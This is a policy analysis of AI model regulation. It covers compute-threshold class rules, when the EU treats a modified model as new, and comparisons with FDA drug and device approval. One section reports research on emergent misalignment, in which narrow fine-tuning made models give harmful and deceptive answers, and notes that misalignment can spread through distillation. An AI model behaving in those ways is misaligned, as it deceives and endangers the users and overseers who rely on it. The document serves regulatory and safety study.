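In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers had switched off the US companies' external filters to measure capability, so this finding doesn't show that Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker than those of the US models. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one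 of ten attempts, while the best US models succeeded in six or seven. A regulator comparing these models would need to consider both capability and safeguards, since the most capable models also had filters in their public versions.

### Identical compute, different products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are exactly the same size because they share the same weights. They therefore have the same training compute, but their safeguards differ. A rule based on training compute will put them in the same class wherever the threshold is.

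Anthropic reported in June that the safeguards on Fable 5, the first version, triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In the remaining sessions, a user of either product would get answers from the same model.

Claude Opus 4.8, which handled the rerouted requests, may have been able to complete some high-risk ones, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as lacking that ability. With its external filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent on CAISI's test of developing software attacks, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. The protection probably depended on Opus 4.8's own safeguards as well as its lower ability. An official who examined only Fable's filter would miss part of what made the product safe.

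Fewer safeguards don't necessarily mean more harm, because the users are different too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic still limited Mythos to vetted partners when it released the 5.1 versions in September. A regulator can't determine who will have access to a product from its weights or test results.

### When the differences favor a class rule

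Whether these differences make a class rule a bad idea depends on how large they are compared with the differences between classes. Statisticians split the total variation as follows:

total variance = between-class variance + within-class variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The between-class part is the variation that would remain if every model had the average risk of its class. The within-class part is the variation around those averages.

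In a hypothetical example, four large models are above a compute threshold and four small ones are below it. Each has a true risk score from 0 to 100, and society would be better off restricting models that score above 50. A class rule restricts the four large models and none of the small ones. Under a model-specific rule, officials test each model and misjudge it 20 percent of the time. They could also use compute as a filter, testing only the large models and leaving the small ones unrestricted.

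| | Risk follows compute | Risk varies within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of large models | 80, 75, 70, 55 | 80, 75, 35, 30 |
| Scores of small models | 45, 30, 25, 20 | 70, 65, 25, 20 |
| Class averages | 70 and 30 | 55 and 45 |
| Between-class variance | 400 | 25 |
| Within-class variance | 87.5 | 512.5 |
| Between-class share of total | 82% | 5% |
| Errors under the class rule | 0 | 4 |
| Expected errors, all models tested | 1.6 | 1.6 |
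| Expected errors, only large models tested | 0.8 | 2.8 |

In the first case, the class rule makes no errors, and individual decisions only add mistakes. In the second, the class rule restricts two safe large models and misses two dangerous small ones, which is no better than tossing a coin for each model. Testing every model is then much better, even though the tests are far from perfect. Testing only the large models helps less, because the two dangerous small ones are never tested.

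Real models probably fall between these cases, and a formula gives the error rate for intermediate ones. Suppose that risk and the logarithm of training compute both follow bell curves, that more compute tends to mean more risk, and that the threshold and the danger line each split the models in half. If compute explains a share R² of the variation in risk, a class rule misclassifies this share of models:

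error rate = arccos(√R²) / π

If compute explains 32 percent of the variation in capability, as Mertens and colleagues found across all models, the class rule is wrong about 31 percent of the time. If it explains 45 percent, the share among major developers, the rule is wrong 27 percent of the time. In either case, the rule does better than officials whose tests misjudge a third of models but worse than officials who misjudge 20 percent. If compute explained only 5 percent of the variation, the rule would be wrong about 43 percent of the time, and even mediocre tests would be more accurate.

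These rates use a score on a knowledge test as a stand-in for risk. A danger that depends mostly on capability should be closer to the first case, and one that depends on honesty or safeguards should be closer to the second. Some dangers, such as a public chatbot that helps with cyberattacks, depend on both. The formula also counts every error equally, however much harm it does.

Regulators don't yet have the data to calculate the split for actual risks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but regulators couldn't use those to compare models within a class unless the companies ran the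 same tests and shared the results with them.

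## When a modified model counts as a new model

Developers update their models often, and other companies adapt them further, so any rule about models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Under individual approval, this definition determines whether an existing permit covers the changed version. Under a class rule, it determines whether a company that changes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. Officials would have more reviews than they could finish if they treated every small change as a new model, but if they ignore changes, they may rely on tests of a version that is no longer in use.

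### What training compute registers

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), sorts changes by whether they can alter the underlying model's behavior. The table adapts the study's list and adds how each change affects the compute count.

| Change | Effect on the weights | Training compute added |
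|---|---|---|
| New chips, or faster code with identical results | None | None |
| New instructions, tools or stored facts about the user | None | None |
| Quantization, which stores each weight with less precision | Rounds them | None |
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Adjusts some or all of them | Usually a small fraction of the original |
| Distillation into a separate student model | Sets the student's weights, not the teacher's | The student's training |

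Counting the compute used to modify a model misses any changes made outside its weights, which can matter a great deal to users. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), describes a Swiss company, Unique AI, that builds agents for banks and insurers. The company gives OpenAI's models new instructions, document search and access to databases but leaves the weights alone, so it concluded that it was not modifying a general-purpose model. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but a bank can't find out what the agent will do by testing OpenAI's model alone.

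A system's behavior can change even when nobody modifies it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. If the maker retrains the scoring system, the alarm system may perform worse.

The AI Act has a separate test, "substantial modification", for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also uses the phrase. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the EU test can work for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. Regulators of vehicles and medical devices also deal with software updates,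 and device makers can get some changes approved in advance. For AI models, though, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will shift behavior.

### The EU's one-third rule

In the EU, whether a modified general-purpose model counts as a new model depends on who modifies it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any changes the provider makes after that, before or after release, are part of the same model. The provider must keep its documentation and any risk assessments current.

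Training compute adds up over a model's life cycle, so a provider that pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and adds 3×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning passes the 10^25 threshold and has to notify the Commission.

One model's life cycle can include quite different products. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model and are apparently one model under the guidelines, although their rates of lying on the MASK test differed. The Commission considered a stricter rule in its consultation draft. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a company's changes to its own model would have created a new model if they took more than a third of the original compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version applies the one-third threshold only to changes made by others.

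An outside company becomes the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

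| Original model | Compute above which an outside modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| 3×10^25 FLOP, known | 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 4.8×10^24 FLOP, known | 1.6×10^24 FLOP |
| General-purpose without systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

The last row depends on the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed as current in July.

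The fallback has the odd effect that a company can become a provider just because it doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 3×10^25. If it knows the original figure, the modification is well below the threshold, but if it doesn't, the modification is above the fallback and the company becomes a provider. This should be rare for open-weight models, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the training compute.

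The Commission chose a fraction because the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. A new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and manage those risks.

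The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to the threshold. Even the largest fine-tunes that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 used less than half the compute the rule requires. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage because most companies can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It also describes the one-third figure as the whole test, although under the guidelines a smaller modification could count.

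The guidelines also leave open whether the compute used for successive modifications should be added together. If a company modifies a model four times, each time with 10 percent of the original compute, the total is 40 percent. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case the Commission counts modifications cumulatively.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. A provider can require this by contract, but if it releases the model under an open-source license, it may lose its exemptions if the terms are too restrictive.

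Control over the weights may help decide such cases. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the weights usually stay with the developer, and the guidelines suggest that the developer might then count as the modifier. A newer FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also ties duties to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

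### A small fine-tune with broad effects

The hardest cases for the one-third rule come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

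The rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley's group had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an ordinary user would notice a misaligned answer.

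Datasets for these experiments are small. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that the standard ones contain 6,000 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code in a single pass. They trained other copies on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general.

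GPT-4o got 23 percentage points worse on a test of deception and 13 points worse on a broader test of alignment. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did in one.

Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token. If the training examples averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tune took about:

6 × (22×10^9) × (2.7×10^6) ≈ 3.6×10^17 FLOP

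The EU threshold for an outside modifier is a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.6×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 4.5 million times the compute used for this fine-tune. To cover it, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from a third to about one thirteen-millionth, which would make almost every company that fine-tunes a model a provider.

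Even a threshold that low would not separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no such effect when they fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts described as educational. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a learning rate 3 percent as high as the default, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment but preserved 98 percent of the model's performance on the coding task. A lower learning rate doesn't change the number of operations, so a compute count can't distinguish the two versions.

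Schreiber and Goldstein consider emergent misalignment avoidable. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared, so a developer could have stopped there. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 percent of task performance. But a developer will know when to stop only if it tests for misalignment during training, and a company that wants a coding assistant may not think to ask the model about violence.

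The model's size and the subject of the training data also affect the risk. In the insecure-code experiments, larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned. That result is less surprising because the alignment test included questions about human safety, a subject close to medical advice.

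A model's good behavior before fine-tuning may not offer much protection against misalignment afterward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pre-training data, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. An official who approved the best-behaved model would have learned little about how its fine-tuned versions would behave.

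The one-third rule can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to decide who has a provider's duties, not to detect danger. It works tolerably well when the original developer hosts the model, since the developer can test customers' fine-tuned versions and shut off a dangerous one. It works poorly for open weights, because the original developer may never hear of the change and the company that modified the model usually has no duties as a model provider. The Commission could still argue that a particular fine-tune had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

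### Measuring the change in behavior

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking at what the modified model does. One of their methods gives the original and modified models a level in each of four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new, or at least meets one criterion for being new. Because the differences are added together, a series of small changes in the same direction can eventually exceed the threshold, which would settle the question Orrick raises about repeated modifications. An alternative formula uses only the largest difference, so it would miss a model that had changed moderately in all four abilities.

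The other method compares individual answers. Two models can both score 75 percent on a test but get different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a similarity measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means that the models always choose the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracy would. The full version of the measure uses the probability a model assigns to each option, which a regulator may not be able to get for a closed model.

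Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability profile because it covers a wide range of tasks and depends less on the choice of test. But it would probably miss emergent misalignment, since the profile might barely change if a model kept its knowledge and reasoning but started giving deceptive answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a propensity profile to future work.

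Such a profile would need more than one extra score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviors had become worse. They used 3,202 test items and tracked capability separately, so that they would not mistake a loss of capability for misalignment. A regulator could borrow this design, though it was built for research and each fine-tune had only one training run.

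Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because they regard that as a policy choice. Any threshold has to allow for chance variation in test scores. Suppose officials test an unchanged model twice on two skills, with a fresh sample of 100 tasks per skill each time, and its true success rate is 75 percent on both. The differences between its first and second scores on the two skills will add up to about 10 points on average. A threshold of 5 points on that total would therefore usually classify the unchanged model as a different one.

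Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the cost of testing as moderate for each model, but the total could be large. In Beijing, more than half of the large models on file are fine-tuned versions of others. To save money, they suggest looking for proxies for the change in behavior, such as the cost of a modification, the compute it used, or the amount and variety of its data. Researchers would vary one kind of modification in steps, for example by storing weights with 8, 6 and then 4 bits, and measure how much the model's behavior changed each time. If the setting predicted the change well, developers could report it instead of running the tests.

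This may work for quantization but looks less promising for fine-tuning, where the results on insecure code depended on the learning rate and on how the prompts described the code. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

### Whether model B is a version of model A

The hypothetical model B, trained on A's outputs, has many of A's abilities but may contain none of its weights.

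If B's developer started from scratch, B had its own pre-training run and is a new model under the EU guidelines. Its developer is a provider, but B is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume that it has systemic risk. This is the most natural reading, but the guidelines also say that distillation makes a model's boundaries hard to define. Endal and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg, who treat distillation as a substantial modification of the teacher model. New York, by contrast, removed distilled models from its law.

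If B were treated as a modified A, the legal status of B's developer would depend on whether it could find out or estimate A's compute, even though the training run would be the same either way. The developer used 5×10^24 FLOP. A third of A's 2×10^26 FLOP is 6.7×10^25, 13 times that amount, so the developer would not become a provider under the one-third rule. If it could not find out or estimate A's compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

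The behavioral methods don't produce a single result either. A and B are 6 points apart on finding software vulnerabilities and 35 points apart on planning laboratory work with pathogens. If those scores serve as a proxy for an ability profile, the distance is 41 points, far more than chance would explain, so B looks like a different model.

Suppose both models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They score 80 and 74 percent, and choose the same option on 90 of 100 questions. Independent models with those scores would agree on about 61, so the CAPA similarity of A and B is (0.90 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.74. On this measure B looks much like A, because it has copied many of A's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

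Whether abilities or mistakes are the right thing to compare depends on what officials want to do. They still have to test B separately because of the gap in abilities, but if A and B make very similar mistakes, that would be a good reason to check B for faults already found in A. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can spread through distillation, so a student model may learn more from its teacher than the skill its developer wanted.

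## What drug approval shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether each new medicine can go on sale, and people who want officials to approve AI models one at a time often cite it. The FDA also uses rules for whole classes of products, which let many nonprescription medicines reach shops without an individual decision.

### A new drug application

A company has to notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation," meaning the regulator requires the tests and uses the results to decide whether the product can be sold. After approval,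 the FDA collects reports of side effects and can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The FDA charges $4,600,753 for a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027, and half as much for one without (FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). In return for the fees, it aims to decide on 90 percent of applications for new active ingredients within about a year, or eight months for priority drugs. Congress must renew this arrangement every five years, and the current version expires on September 30, 2027 (BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026)).

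The fee is a small part of the total cost. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies spend most of the money on the experiments before the decision. Those experiments also eliminate most drugs. Industry figures for 2011 to 2020 give the share of drugs that passed each stage, from Phase I to the FDA's decision:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

The FDA approved about 91 percent of the drugs that companies submitted, but only 8 percent of those that entered Phase I trials. Companies rarely submit a drug they expect to fail, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the FDA is lenient.

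### Medicines that skip most of this

For many common nonprescription products, such as antacids and sunscreens, the FDA writes a monograph that lists the permitted active ingredients, doses and label wording. Any company that follows the monograph can sell its product without individual approval.

A class rule like this can be slow to update. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting of AI models but concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years or even decades to act. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after Europe and Asia started using it. The FDA regulates sunscreen ingredients under a monograph, so the delay was in updating a class rule.

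Generic drugs need individual approval, but their makers can rely on the original drug's trials. A generic must have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and must deliver about the same amount of the ingredient to the blood. The FDA compares blood levels of the two drugs, and the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

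The hypothetical models A and B show why the shared ingredient matters. On the vulnerability test, B scores 74 and A scores 80, a ratio of 0.925. With 100 separate tasks for each model, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.05, so B would just pass the generic drug standard. But on planning laboratory work with pathogens, the ratio is 0.5, and B would fail badly. Two pills with the same blood levels should have the same effects throughout the body because they contain the same molecule, whereas two AI models with similar scores on one skill may have little else in common.

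### Cerivastatin and the other statins

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, so they look like a natural class. All of them can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure. Bayer withdrew its statin, cerivastatin, in August 2001 after reports of 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis in the United States. FDA researchers then compared the six statins that had been on the market.

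| Statin | US prescriptions (millions) | Reported deaths from rhabdomyolysis | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |

Cerivastatin accounted for 2 percent of prescriptions and 42 percent of the reported deaths. Doctors don't report every death, so the true rates were probably higher, but underreporting is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

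A regulator that looked only at the class would have seen 0.15 deaths per million prescriptions and probably left all six drugs on sale, including cerivastatin. Banning the class would have been a worse mistake, because the other five drugs prevent heart attacks and were linked to 42 reported deaths in 474 million prescriptions.

Individual approval hadn't caught the problem either. If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of n patients, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000 patients. The FDA and Bayer found out how dangerous cerivastatin was because doctors named the drug when they reported deaths, which let researchers separate it from the rest of its class.

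### Rofecoxib and celecoxib

Rofecoxib and celecoxib are COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers designed to cause less stomach damage than older drugs. Merck withdrew rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004 after a trial with about 2,600 patients. In the trial, heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 on a placebo.

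A trial of celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, soon raised concerns too. Serious heart problems or strokes affected 1.0 percent of patients on a placebo, 2.3 percent on 400 milligrams a day and 3.4 percent on 800 milligrams. The two trials used different definitions and doses, so comparing them can't show which drug was safer. In April 2005 the FDA concluded that the danger was probably common to the class and that it couldn't use the data to rank the drugs.

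The FDA let celecoxib stay on sale with the agency's strongest type of warning, and required a similar warning on older prescription painkillers such as ibuprofen. It also asked Pfizer to withdraw a third COX-2 inhibitor, valdecoxib, partly because of severe skin reactions. In 2016 a trial with about 24,000 arthritis patients found that moderate doses of celecoxib were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

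A class-wide ban in 2004 would therefore have removed a drug that later compared well with the alternatives, while a rule that kept the whole class on sale would have kept rofecoxib. But the case for individual decisions is weaker here than for the statins, because the heart risk extended beyond one drug and a class-wide warning was a sensible response. The FDA could combine the two designs by warning about the whole class and deciding drug by drug which ones could stay on sale.

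### The ban on fentanyl's relatives

Class rules have a clearer advantage when a maker can easily replace a banned product with a near-copy. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors use it to treat severe pain, but illegal versions have killed many thousands of people. Chemists can alter the molecule slightly to make an analogue, a different substance that may have similar effects.

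The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban fentanyl analogues one by one, usually after people had died. Weedn, Zaney and colleagues (2021) report in *Fentanyl-related substance scheduling as an effective drug control strategy* that new drugs appeared about every two weeks for a time. The government estimated that about 3,024 fentanyl derivatives were possible. Prosecutors could charge someone over an unlisted analogue, but they had to prove in each case that its structure and effects were similar to those of a banned drug.

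In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, the most restrictive category of controlled drugs. Congress made this permanent in 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. The class includes any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another, so a substance can be illegal before anyone has made it or listed it. Drugs that officials have scheduled individually follow their own rules, so hospitals can still use fentanyl itself.

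In GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, law enforcement reports of analogues not individually scheduled fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19. Most of that fall occurred because the DEA had individually scheduled 11 analogues shortly before the class order, which removed 5,065 reports from the later figure. With those reports included, the fall is 17 percent.

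The better evidence is that new analogues nearly stopped appearing. Weedn and colleagues say that they "died away" in 2018 and credit the class order. DEA officials also credited the individual bans and China's class-wide ban of May 2019, while GAO did not try to determine the cause. Canada had a similar decline. According to *Fentanyl, carfentanil and other fentanyl analogues in Canada’s illicit opioid supply*, analogues other than carfentanil were in 22.0 percent of fentanyl-type samples in 2015 and 4.5 percent in 2022. The US order probably discouraged near-copies, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

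Suppliers could still switch to drugs outside the class. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* notes that the American and Chinese bans have been associated with the emergence of other synthetic opioids, including nitazenes, which have a different chemical structure. The United States has returned to banning nitazenes individually, and the DEA (2025) added seven more in October 2025. China, Canada and the United Kingdom control them as a class (Federal Register, 2026), and a Senate bill would do the same in the United States.

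A chemical definition can also cover substances that aren't dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the effects of many drugs in the class are unknown and that the law provides no fast way to remove a harmless one. Nitazenes, another class, range from about as potent as morphine to 1,000 times as potent, and *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* identifies a new one as a possible treatment for pain and addiction.

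Congress accepted these errors partly because few fentanyl analogues have a known medical use, and it made research on Schedule I drugs easier in the same law. Criminal justice groups told GAO that the ban could still send people to prison over substances with no harmful effect. Wrongly restricting an AI model would usually do more harm, because most models near any plausible threshold have many legitimate users.

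### Devices approved by comparison

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States don't need the full trials that new drugs do. Under the 510(k) process, the maker instead shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but its technology can differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

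The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so small differences can add up over a long chain. If each device were 5 percent less reliable than the last, the tenth successor would be about 60 percent as reliable as the original (0.95^10). An AI regulator would have the same problem if it waived review for any model that scored no more than 3 points higher than its predecessor on a hacking test. Ten releases could add 30 points without a review. The regulator could avoid this by comparing every version with the last one that officials fully tested.

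The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA cleared in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British data, about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. Researchers later traced the chain of comparisons behind its clearance through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Boston Scientific recalled a surgical mesh sling in 1999, but rival slings that the FDA had cleared by comparison with it stayed on sale. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) process because it wasn't designed to establish that devices are safe and effective.

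AI-enabled devices add another difficulty because their makers want to keep retraining them. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to catch at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If an update passed, the company could release it without asking the FDA again, but adding tumor diagnosis would require a new review.

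This works because the company can say in advance what should improve and what must stay the same. A developer of general-purpose AI could write a similar plan for updating a cybersecurity filter. The developer would struggle to write one for a new round of post-training that changes thousands of abilities, especially since narrow fine-tuning can cause bad behavior on unrelated tasks.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

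The idea of an FDA for AI goes back at least a decade. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2016 proposal and the 2023 congressional testimony of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that an FDA-like system should weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale deployment. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the government might require AI models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The tech industry and other White House officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. President Trump postponed signing the planned order at the last minute (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026), and the June version ruled out using its testing provisions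 as a licensing system.

Sexton's August proposal is one of the most developed since then. It would require every frontier model to pass an independent evaluation before public release. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. The evaluator could be either CAISI (the government's AI testing center) or a private auditor licensed by the government. Sexton admits that the White House could interfere with a government evaluator and that private auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit.

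The comparison with drugs is weakest on intended use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so it can weigh the benefits for those patients against the side effects. A general-purpose model might write a poem, diagnose a disease and look for software flaws on the same day. Supporters can reply that officials need to examine only the uses that could cause a catastrophe, and that doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA never reviewed. But a doctor decides who gets the drug and can be sued for negligence, and Carpenter and Ezell note that similar institutions are only beginning to develop for AI. Sexton's plan to give trusted defenders early access would provide something like a prescription system, but only until the public release.

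No one can measure a general-purpose model's total benefit the way a trial measures a drug's effect on blood pressure. This matters because people could lose a lot from delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy and do more harm than delaying a treatment. Supporters of AI approval could drop the benefit test and ask only whether a model is safe, as Sexton's proposal does. US drug law did the same from 1938 until 1962, when it began to require proof of effectiveness as well. Still, almost any useful model carries some risk, and officials can't judge how much to accept without at least a rough idea of what people would lose without the model.

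A drug is also much more stable than an AI product. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so researchers can combine their experiences, as they did with cerivastatin. The comparison holds for a model's weights, because a developer can freeze them and give officials an exact copy. It fails when someone changes the filters, adds tools or fine-tunes a downloaded copy. Supporters can borrow the FDA's change plans for the original developer's updates, but not for changes made by thousands of other people who have the weights.

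A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved and poses little danger, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal and use an unreleased AI model. Officials might therefore need to approve some stages of development as well as the release, much as the FDA reviews plans for a drug's first human trial.

Researchers can run controlled trials for some AI risks by randomly giving some people access to a model and comparing how well each group completes a task. Automated tests are also much cheaper than treating patients, so a tester could make 3 million attempts to get around a safeguard. If none worked, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about one in a million, but only for attempts like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that the testers missed. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming to the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include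 a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers, by contrast, usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on how to measure them.

Even in medicine, regulators can't rely on companies to complete testing after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A regulator that approved AI models on limited evidence and relied on later monitoring would need stronger enforcement than the FDA's.

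Critics also have practical objections. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* predicts that approval would favor large companies because they can pay lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a startup. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues for collaborative testing and safeguards for specific risks instead. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government dislikes. Sexton has the same fear about the existing system, citing the June order against Anthropic, but concludes that a mandatory process with transparent evaluations would leave less room for favoritism. That seems right only if the law limits the reasons officials can use to block a model.

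Carpenter and Ezell don't think these difficulties rule out approval forever. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials act only after a product was on the market, and scientists developed modern clinical trials over the following decades. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports, then add approval when the tests are good enough. But a catastrophe could come first. Congress created premarket drug review in 1938 after a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might be much harder to recover from.

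## What vehicle approval shows

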